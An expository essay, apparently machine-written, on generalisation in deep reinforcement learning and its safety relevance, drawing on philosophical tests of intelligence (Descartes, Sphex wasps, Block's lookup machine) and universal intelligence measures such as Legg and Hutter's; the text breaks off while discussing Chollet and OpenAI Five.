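# Generalisation as a hallmark of intelligence, and why it matters for deep reinforcement learning agents in safety-critical settings

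## What it means for a learning agent to generalise

A learning agent generalises when it performs well in environments or situations that were not part of its training. Many definitions of intelligence require some form of this ability. Engineers have a more practical reason to care about it, because they often train agents in simulators or on past records, which never exactly match the world in which the agent later acts. The mismatch matters most where a mistake can kill or injure someone.

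### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

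A three-by-three grid can illustrate these ideas. The agent starts in the bottom-left square and can move one square up, down, left or right at a time. The goal is at the right-hand end of the middle row, and the top-left corner holds lava. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Each run, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters the lava or has made ten moves. The moves "right, right, up" lead to the goal.

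A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In the grid, the agent might observe the full state. A robot with a camera usually observes less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a maze where a door looks the same from many different places, each requiring a different action. A policy can handle this by using a memory of earlier observations as well as the latest one.

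The quantity that the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the three-move route to the goal has a return of about 0.98 and a five-move detour about 0.96, so discounting favours the shorter route. Expected return is the average of G over any randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy. From here on, the grid example uses γ = 1, so an episode has a return of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and expected return is the probability of success.

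### How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns

In a world as small as the grid, a learning algorithm can keep a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. There are far too many possible camera images for that. A table also doesn't let the agent apply what it learns about one state to similar states, as *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. This is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in an observation and outputs values or action probabilities.

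Training runs in a loop. The agent acts under its current policy, the algorithm uses the resulting observations, actions and rewards to adjust the parameters, and the agent collects more data under the new policy. Algorithms differ mainly in how they adjust the parameters.

Q-learning trains the network to estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm shifts its old estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action it estimates for the next state. In the grid, the move into the goal gets a high value first. Over later episodes that value spreads backwards, square by square, until it reaches the start. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one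 to keep exploring.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and after an episode the algorithm raises the probability of the actions taken in proportion to the return that followed them. The resulting updates are noisy, so many systems add a second network that estimates values to steady them. Researchers call this combination an actor-critic method.

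Two features of this procedure affect generalisation. First, the agent's own policy generates the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, so an agent that has settled on one route sees little of the rest of the grid. Second, an agent that has memorised "right, right, up" and an agent that looks for the goal and walks to it both earn a return of 1, so the objective doesn't favour the second agent as long as training uses only this one layout.

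### Families of environments

Telling the two agents apart requires more than one environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of environments as a contextual Markov decision process. Each environment in the family has a context c, which may be a random seed, an identifying number or a list of physical parameters. The context stays fixed during an episode and can change between episodes. A probability distribution over contexts describes how often each environment appears, and the training distribution is the one that the training environments come from.

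The context can change the layout, the dynamics, the appearance or the reward. A change in layout might move the goal or the lava. A change in dynamics might make the floor slippery, so that a move sometimes carries the agent two squares. If only the appearance changes, the lava might be blue instead of red. If the reward changes, a different square might count as the goal, and the agent usually needs some indication of the new goal. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and dynamics with a smart thermostat trained to hold a building at 22°C. Asking it to hold 18°C instead changes the reward, while moving it to another building with the target still at 22°C changes the dynamics.

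The same description fits larger problems. In medicine, each patient is a context, since patients respond differently to the same treatment. For a self-driving car, the context includes the destination, as well as the weather, which affects what the cameras record, and the road surface, which affects how the car responds. Test environments cover these kinds of variation unevenly. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state (chiefly the layout) and 29 the appearance, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. They attribute this partly to convenience, because changing a simulated world's layout or appearance is easier than building one whose physics can change.

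A second layout of the grid swaps the goal and the lava, so the lava is at the right-hand end of the middle row and the goal is in the top-left corner. The memorised route "right, right, up" now takes the agent into the lava. A policy that bases its moves on the positions of the goal and the lava goes "up, up" and reaches the goal, and it also succeeds in the original layout.

An agent can read the positions of the goal and the lava only if its observations include them. Suppose the two layouts are equally common and the agent sees only its own square. The first special square it reaches, if it reaches one, is the goal in one layout and lava in the other, so no policy can succeed in more than half of the episodes, however long the agent trains. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a simpler version with two contexts and two actions, in which the agent is rewarded only when its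 action differs from the context. An agent that cannot see the context cannot work out the right action. *Before We Adapt* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that predict the results of their own moves, which can be expected to make errors near obstacles that have moved if their observations leave out the new positions. Some failures to generalise therefore come from information missing from the observations, and more training on the same observations will not fix them.

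### The generalisation gap

Let J(π) stand for the average return of policy π over a set of contexts. The generalisation gap is

J_train(π) − J_test(π),

the average on the training environments minus the average on unseen ones. If the original layout is the only training environment and the exchanged layout the only test, the memorising agent has a gap of 1 − 0 = 1 and the position-reading agent a gap of 1 − 1 = 0.

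Most agents fall somewhere in between. A hypothetical agent trained on 200 layouts of a larger grid might reach the goal in 98% of episodes on those layouts and 70% on layouts it has never seen. The gap is 28 percentage points, and researchers measure the same quantity in real agents. The change looks worse as a failure rate, which rises fifteenfold, from 2% to 30%.

An agent can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that moves at random does about equally badly everywhere, so its gap is close to zero. An agent with 60% success on both sets of layouts also has a gap of zero, but it fails more often on new layouts than the agent with the 28-point gap. The gap can also be misleading for other reasons, for instance if the unseen layouts happen to be harder than the training ones, or if rewards in the two sets are on different scales. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents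 first by their performance on the test environments and using the gap as a supplement. They consider the gap useful when a user cares less about the highest average performance than about assurance that the agent will perform in deployment much as it did in training.

Neither measure shows how harmful an agent's failures are, which matters for safety. In the grid, an agent that wanders until its ten moves run out scores 0, and so does an agent that walks into the lava. Thirty failures in a hundred therefore give the same average return whether they are harmless delays or deaths. A designer can help by giving lava a large negative reward, but an average can still hide a few disastrous contexts among many easy ones.

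### Four problems that share a name

In the older reinforcement learning literature, "generalisation" meant coping with new situations inside a single environment. An agent that generalises in this sense can start from a square of the original layout that it never visited in training and still find the goal. A neural network can often do this because similar states have similar features. Its success doesn't show that it can cope with a different layout, where the same action in a familiar square may have different consequences.

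A harder problem is to handle new environments from the training distribution, where the layouts are new but the process that generates them is the same. OpenAI built Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, to test this. A random seed determines each level, and under the standard protocol an agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. The imaginary agent that fell from 98% to 70% faced a problem of this type.

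Under distribution shift, an agent is deployed in environments drawn from a different distribution than those it trained on. The usual example is moving from a simulator to a physical robot. The new conditions may fall outside the training range, such as a floor more slippery than any the agent has encountered. They may also combine familiar conditions in a new way, such as an icy, narrow corridor when the agent has only crossed ice and narrow corridors separately.

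In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) try to make the term "shift" more precise by asking which part of the agent's interaction with its environment has changed. They distinguish changes in the starting states, the way observations arise from states, the dynamics, the reward, and the machinery that runs the policy, such as a move to a chip with lower numerical precision. Robustness to one of these changes does not establish robustness to another. The change can occur between training and deployment or during deployment. Obstacles that advance one square per step do not count as a shift unless the rule for their movement changes.

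A shift can also be hard to notice. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes. Later it starts on the left in only 30%, but its camera image is now mirrored, so it still appears to start on the left in 70%. The change may become noticeable only when the agent moves.

Adaptation by further learning is different again, because the agent may keep training in the new environment. The memorising agent could adapt to the exchanged layout by entering the lava, perhaps several times, until it came to prefer another route. Zero-shot generalisation requires the agent to perform well with no further training in the new environment. Kirk and colleagues defend this stricter requirement, arguing that current algorithms often learn too slowly and too dangerously to learn in the real world. Even an agent that will continue to learn has to be reasonably good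 when it is first deployed. They add that inspectors who have verified or audited a policy would probably have to repeat the work after each update.

Researchers differ on whether to call it generalisation or adaptation when a policy with a memory changes its behaviour during an episode while its parameters stay fixed. For example, an agent might slip on its first move and then keep away from the edge of the lava. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot generalisation if it happens within a single episode, while Wibowo and colleagues call learning from the interaction history adaptation. The first usage suits questions of safety better, because what matters for safety is whether the first episode in the new environment goes well, however the policy achieves that.

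### Safety-critical settings and guarantees

A setting is safety-critical if failure in it can cause death, injury, or serious or irreversible damage. Examples are health care, industrial control and driving, where, as Jeen notes, unrestricted trial and error would endanger people or expensive equipment. Entering the lava square represents such a failure if the agent cannot start another episode.

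A guarantee is a proved statement that performance or risk stays within a stated limit under stated assumptions. An agent's 70% success rate on a thousand test layouts is a measurement, whereas a proof that, with 99% confidence, its success rate on new layouts from the same distribution is at least 65% would be a guarantee. That guarantee would no longer hold if the distribution changed.

Generalisation depends heavily on assumptions about how the training environments relate to the rest. Kirk and colleagues think it almost certainly impossible to prove anything about performance from the idea of a family of environments alone, because one can always construct a family whose training members are no guide to the others. For example, red might mark the lava in every training layout and the goal in every other layout. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training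 Contexts* (2025) likewise calls the problem impossible without enough structure and prior information when the agent has only a few contexts to learn from.

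## The argument that intelligent behaviour must adapt to change

The idea that an intelligent agent must cope with unfamiliar conditions is much older than machine learning. The French philosopher René Descartes relied on it in *Discourse on the Method* (1637) when he proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first was conversation. A machine might utter words, and even cry out in pain when touched in a certain place, but Descartes thought it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. The second was action in general. He thought a machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but would fail at others, which would reveal that it had acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

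Descartes expected machines to fail because they need a particular arrangement of their organs for each action, whereas reason is "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. To match a person, a machine would need a separate arrangement for every situation that life might present. Descartes called this "morally impossible", which at the time meant too improbable to take seriously in practice, but not contradictory.

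Descartes was wrong about what machines can do with words, since programs now converse fluently on almost any subject, but later definitions of intelligence kept his criterion of adaptability. Alfred Binet, who devised the first widely used intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, listed the ability to adapt oneself to circumstances among the essentials of intelligence, along with judgement, practical sense and initiative. William Stern, the German psychologist who proposed the intelligence quotient in 1912, defined intelligence as a general capacity to adjust one's thinking to new requirements. In the 1980s the American psychologist Robert Sternberg described it as mental activity directed at adapting to, selecting and shaping the environments that matter to one's life. Under Sternberg's definition, a person can also act intelligently by moving to a better environment or altering the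 present one, instead of changing their own behaviour. He also included the contrasting abilities to deal with novel tasks and to make familiar ones automatic.

### The premises

The reasoning behind these definitions can be set out in four steps.

1. Agents show intelligence in achieving goals.
2. The conditions that decide which actions achieve a goal vary, and no one can foresee all of them.
3. A fixed response that suits one set of conditions fails when the conditions change.
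4. Therefore, intelligent behaviour must adapt to changes in conditions.

In this argument, adapting means changing behaviour when the environment changes, so as to still achieve one's goals. A fixed response is the same sequence of actions whatever the conditions, such as "right, right, up" in the three-by-three grid. A fixed rule, however, can produce different actions in different conditions. The policy that takes the positions of the goal and the lava as input stays the same, but it sends the agent right in one layout and up in the other. Because the conclusion is about behaviour, an agent can satisfy it without learning anything new.

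The conclusion also makes adaptivity a necessary but not a sufficient condition of intelligence, so every intelligent agent is adaptive, but an adaptive system need not be intelligent. A thermostat adapts to colder weather by turning up the heating to keep a room at the right temperature. Few people would call it intelligent, but that doesn't contradict the argument.

The argument depends largely on the second half of premise 2, because if designers could foresee every set of conditions, they could store a suitable response for each. This is easy in the small grid. With the agent's starting square fixed, the goal can be in any of eight squares and the lava in any of the remaining seven, so a list of 56 routes would cover every layout. But a ten-by-ten grid with a fixed start and goal, where each of the other 98 squares may or may not hold lava, has 2⁹⁸ layouts, or about 3 × 10²⁹, which is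 too many to list.

### The wasp that repeats itself

The best-known illustration of premise 3 is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes inside to look round, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look round again. In the popular version, she does this however often the cricket is moved, forty times on one occasion, and never pulls it straight in. She is following a fixed sequence, although it looks like forethought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for three decades.

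The story is misleading about wasps. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879 and reported forty repetitions with one wasp. But Fabre also tested wasps of the same species from another colony. After two or three repetitions, the first of them seized the cricket and dragged it directly into the burrow, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre still treated the stubborn wasps as the normal case. When George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test in the United States, their wasp changed her behaviour after four displacements on each of two days and after seven on another. The engineer Dean Wooldridge seems to have taken the story in 1963 from a popular book that reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out, and cognitive scientists copied his version.

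In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen positions around the burrow, two to eight centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times. Ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in from a new position, five gave up looking for it, and four dropped out for other reasons. Some wasps therefore do repeat the routine endlessly, but this is not the standard behaviour of the genus.

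Even the repetition may not be a failure, because some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can grip the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey was almost certainly useful, because prey pulled in carelessly can jam in the burrow. Other observations show flexibility that the cricket test doesn't measure. Females of one related species keep several nests at once, inspect each larva, and bring more or fewer caterpillars according to what they find. Another wasp had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

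This evidence doesn't undermine premise 3. A wasp that really repeated herself for ever would fail to feed her young, and people who believe the story readily conclude that she isn't intelligent. The evidence does show that an animal can be rigid about one change and flexible about another. Similarly, an agent that is robust to one kind of distribution shift may not be robust to another. We therefore have to specify the change before we can say whether an animal or agent adapts to it.

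### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

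Block imagined a machine that would pass a conversation test lasting up to an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in that time and keeps those in which the second party's contributions make sense. To stay consistent, the programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge types again, it finds the conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far, picks one and types the fourth. Every reply is sensible, but the machine only matches strings. In Block's view, it has the intelligence of a toaster, and any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

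He compared it with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears brilliant against both. Jones plays black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Once people learn the trick, they stop taking his moves as a sign of his intelligence.

Block's machine does not refute the claim that intelligent behaviour must adapt. A counterexample would be an intelligent agent that cannot adapt, whereas Block describes a machine that responds aptly to everything and isn't intelligent. If he is right, wide-ranging and apt behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how the agent produces the behaviour, but adaptivity could still be necessary. Block also discusses cases that look more like counterexamples, such as a paralysed person, or an intelligent being who has reasons to act stupid. Neither behaves adaptively,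 but both still have the capacity to do so, and the argument survives if its conclusion is about capacity.

The machine does show that behaviour can be adaptive, in the sense defined above, without generalisation. Its list of replies never changes, but it can still respond when the judge changes the subject because the programmers have already written a reply. It never generalises, since no conversation is new to it. Anyone who argues from adaptivity to generalisation has to explain why real agents can't work in the same way.

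### Why no agent can store every reply

The explanation is the size of the list. If a judge has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and a conversation lasts 20 turns, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible histories, roughly a thousand times the number of atoms in the Sun. Real conversation is far less restricted. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's test. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) allows the judge up to 500 characters a turn, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Over a whole conversation of about fifty exchanges, the machine would need a reply at some 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ points. The table would also have to store pauses, because a judge who asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203 will expect Aunt Bertha to take longer over the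 second.

Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes could fit inside a head.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted the logical point and asked how long such a machine could last in the actual universe. A store of N bits can hold replies to no more than about N histories. The number of possible histories doubles with each bit of information in the judge's remarks, so the store runs out after about log₂ N bits. Shieber put the capacity of the observable universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately generous figure, which limits the judge's remarks to about 670 bits. At roughly five bits per English word,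 that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe's capacity were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger, the limit would be only about 800 words. Shieber also rejected the appeal to infinitely divisible matter, because current physics limits the information in a region however finely its matter divides.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, later lowered the limit to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time signals need to cross a very large store. For a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds.

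These figures show that Block's machine could not in practice have a separate arrangement for each occasion, though it is logically possible. Descartes tried to show the same for machines in general. The figures don't show that a machine must lack reason, because a machine needn't store its replies one by one. In McDermott's example, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and promises to ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that can put the name in a storage slot needs only one branch, which also works for names its programmers never thought of. McDermott bars such devices from the table, because a program that uses enough of them is no longer a table.

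The storage slot is a small case of generalisation. An agent of ordinary size that can talk sensibly about anything for more than a few seconds must answer remarks for which it has no stored reply. The same holds for an agent in the ten-by-ten grid. When conditions combine in too many ways to list, an agent can adapt to them only by generalising, and the three premises leave out this step.

### Two further replies to Block

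Shieber's calculations do not settle whether Block judged his imaginary machine correctly. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On this view, the example supports a form of behaviourism. If that is right, the machine's behaviour is deficient in some way, and the example no longer shows that fully adaptive behaviour can exist without intelligence.

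A list recorded last year contains no knowledge of this week's news, which is a possible shortfall. Block considered this objection and replied that an intelligent person can be ignorant of current events too, and that the programmers could write the part of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. His reply seems fair as far as conversation goes, since the list would also contain sensible responses to a judge who explained the news.

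McDermott challenges Block's judgement that the machine is obviously mindless. Suppose someone writes a program that models a human mind and that people accept as intelligent. An automatic procedure could then transform it, step by step, into a table of everything it would say in an hour. Programmers often work out answers in advance like this to save time later. No team of people writes the replies, so the intelligence couldn't belong to anyone else. McDermott concludes that whatever mental states one grants to the original program, one should also grant to the table. The argument assumes that a computer model of the mind is possible, and a reader may still feel that the intelligence went into making the table and not into consulting it. But the argument weakens Block's case, and with it the case against sufficiency, although the question of necessity doesn't depend on who is right.

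### When flexibility pays

Premise 2 is that conditions vary. Whether adaptation is useful depends on how much they vary and whether an agent can detect the variation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, set out in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), is that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity, by which he means variety in the conditions it faces. Adaptation helps only if this variety affects how well the agent does and the conditions have a stable link to something the agent can observe.

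A simple model shows the trade-off. A creature lives in a world with two states, and each state calls for a different action. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. A fixed creature always takes the action that suits the commoner state. If that state holds a proportion p of the time, it earns p on average. A flexible creature observes a cue that identifies the state with accuracy a, and it pays a cost c for the senses and nervous system it needs. It earns a − c, so flexibility pays when

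a − c > p.

If the cue is 90% accurate and flexibility reduces the payoff by 0.1, the flexible creature earns 0.8. The fixed creature does worse, earning 0.6, if the common state holds 60% of the time, but does better, earning 0.95, if it holds 95% of the time.

In the second case, the cue would not help even if using it took no resources. Out of 1,000 occasions, 50 are in the rare state, and the cue correctly signals 45 of them. It also wrongly signals the rare state on 95 of the 950 common occasions. A signal of the rare state is therefore right only 45 times in 140, so the best policy is to ignore it. When the common state holds 60% of the time, the same signal is right 360 times in 420.

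The comparison changes again if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the wrong action in the rare state earns −10 instead of 0. With the common state at 95%, the fixed creature now earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. The flexible one makes that mistake only 0.5% of the time and earns 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. An agent that faces rare but disastrous conditions can therefore need flexibility even in a world that hardly ever changes.

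The model also illustrates what can go wrong when training and deployment differ. If the common state always holds in training, the fixed policy earns 1 there and the flexible one 0.8, so a procedure that selects for reward will favour the fixed policy. If the common state then holds 60% of the time in deployment, the fixed policy earns 0.6, while the flexible one would still have earned 0.8.

People can also avoid the need for flexibility by keeping the environment constant. A factory that delivers every part to a robot arm in the same position can use a fixed movement, which will probably be cheaper and more reliable than one that depends on a camera. Under Sternberg's definition, the engineers' arrangement would count as intelligent because they shaped the environment to suit the task, although the arm itself only has to move accurately.

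### The specialist

Descartes argued that outperforming people at one task does not prove that something has a mind. He observed that some animals surpass people at particular tasks but show no skill at others, and that a clock keeps time more exactly than people can. If superior performance proved that these animals had minds, they would have more reason than people and would surpass them in everything. He concluded that their performance must come from how their organs are arranged. The same reasoning applies to a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that intelligent behaviour must adapt to change.

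The reply is circular, because only someone who already believes that reason is a universal instrument will expect an animal with more of it to do better at everything. Someone who considers a specialised system intelligent can say that intelligence comes in separate kinds, and that the chess program has a lot of one kind.

A better reply is that, within chess, the program adapts and generalises to an extraordinary degree. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions, and most games soon reach one that is new to it. It must then find a good move against an opponent who is trying to make its plans fail. The program is therefore no counterexample to the claim that intelligent behaviour must adapt. At most it counts against the stronger claim that intelligent behaviour must adapt to every sort of change, which the three premises never supported. They concern conditions that affect an agent's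 goals, and conditions in a kitchen do not affect a game of chess.

Chess programmers have built a closer approximation to a fixed specialist, a set of tables that list the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. A program that consults these tables plays such endings perfectly, better than any person, by lookup alone. It is a version of Block's machine small enough to build. Like McDermott's imaginary table, the chess tables came from an automatic procedure, not from authors who thought up each move. They don't cover positions with eight pieces, but a program that evaluates positions can still play those, with some loss of accuracy. Many people would say that only the second program plays intelligently, even though the first never makes a mistake within its range.

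That judgement puts generalisation above performance, but leaves open how widely an intelligent agent must generalise. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that averages performance over all computable environments, while the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no agent can outperform the others on average when every possible environment is weighted equally.

### What kind of "must" the conclusion contains

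The premises are about achieving goals, so they most directly support a claim about what helps an agent achieve them. An agent that reliably achieves its goals has to adapt when the relevant conditions vary, cues reveal the variation, and there are too many combinations to store. This is a claim about the world, and it does not hold in some of the circumstances the model describes.

The argument becomes a claim about the concept of intelligence only if we add that nothing counts as intelligent unless it can succeed under varied conditions. Stern stipulates this in his definition, which leaves little for the argument to prove. Someone who calls any superb performance intelligent makes no factual error, but they must then count the endgame table as intelligent, and probably Descartes's clock too. Most people seem to use the word in a way that excludes both.

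For anyone judging an unfamiliar agent, the conclusion is most useful as a claim that changing the conditions can provide evidence of what was producing the agent's performance. Only a new layout distinguishes the memorising agent from the position-reading one, and Jones's trick is exposed if one of the grandmasters leaves the room.

The strength of the evidence from such tests depends on how the tester chooses them. Shieber calculated that an agent able to handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has less than an e^(−k/16) chance of succeeding in more than three-quarters of k conversations drawn at random. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The calculation requires independent draws from the whole range of conversations. Fabre made the same change forty times to the same wasp, so he learned a good deal about how she responded to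 a displaced cricket but very little about how she would cope with other changes.

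## How wide a range of environments intelligence requires

Whether a specialised system such as a chess program counts as intelligent depends on how wide a range of environments intelligence requires. Researchers have proposed answers ranging from every environment a computer could simulate to only the tasks people find useful.

### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the widest answer. They drew on definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

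Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π. It is a weighted sum of the agent's performance in each environment μ.

The performance V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in and must find out from its observations and rewards.

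The sum covers every computable environment, meaning any that a computer program can simulate. These environments may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. They include chess and both layouts of the three-by-three grid, and Legg and Hutter see no evidence that the physical world is not computable.

K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A trillion coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the sequence. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. Some unequal weighting is necessary, because the total would be infinite if infinitely many environments had the same positive weight.

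Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth, which an examiner would mark wrong. Simplicity in this sense differs from ease, since an environment with intricate behaviour is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

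Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others scores 0.25. A generalist that gets 0.6 in each scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244. The specialist scores slightly higher, although the generalist does better in two of the three environments.

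Specialists do much worse over the full set of environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performs very well in one environment, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so this environment has little weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time. A learner that remembers two steps ranks higher still, because it can cope with an environment that gives a reward only when the agent alternates between two actions. One that also plans two steps ahead will give up a small reward at the bottom of a playground slide to climb up and earn a larger one on the way down.

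AIXI, a theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A practical test could only estimate Υ from a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

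*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Likewise, in the small example, the 5-bit environment contributes at most 0.031 to a maximum score of 0.406, so an agent could fail there completely and lose very little. This would be a poor way to judge a self-driving car, because an unusual combination of weather, road and traffic takes many bits to describe and may be the one in which the car kills someone.

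### The choice of description language

The length of a description depends on the programming language. Suppose the first environment in the example takes 3 bits to describe in a second language, and the second environment takes 2. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.244, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language can alter the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple languages. They had some reason to expect this, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language alters K by at most a constant. An agent that only predicts therefore makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes on any computable sequence if it starts with the wrong language.

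Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that acts, unlike a predictor, may never recover from a bad prior. A predictor learns the right answer after every guess, but the agent observes only the results of the actions it has taken, and one bad action can ruin everything that follows.

Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, such as doing nothing, but gives no reward ever again after the agent first departs from it. They choose a language in which this environment has a very short description. AIXI, using that language, considers the environment highly probable and departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. While it follows the policy, it can't learn whether it is really in that environment, because its observations are the same either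 way.

So for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a language in which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can also score near the minimum. Suppose 99% of the weight falls on an environment where AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99.

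These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One attempt ranked languages by how easily they simulate each other, but the calculation had no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard language leaves open which standard to choose, and it might not exclude every contrived language. To make AIXI keep following a policy whose expected reward stays above one-thousandth, Leike and Hutter need a language that runs ordinary programs using only about ten extra bits.

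Another way to avoid choosing weights would be to call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This rule cannot rank a specialist against a generalist, because each does better than the other in some environments. Applied to all computable environments, it ranks no agent above any other. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that leads both to the first point where they diverge and then rewards only the action of whichever agent one wants to favour. The computer scientist Pei Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes more generally that a comparison may leave some pairs unranked, in which case no single number can represent it.

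### Efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong measure of intelligence, however many environments it covers. Developers can produce skill at a known task by building in their own knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored and copies the action recorded there. With enough data, the table could master any video game while hardly generalising.

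His real example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

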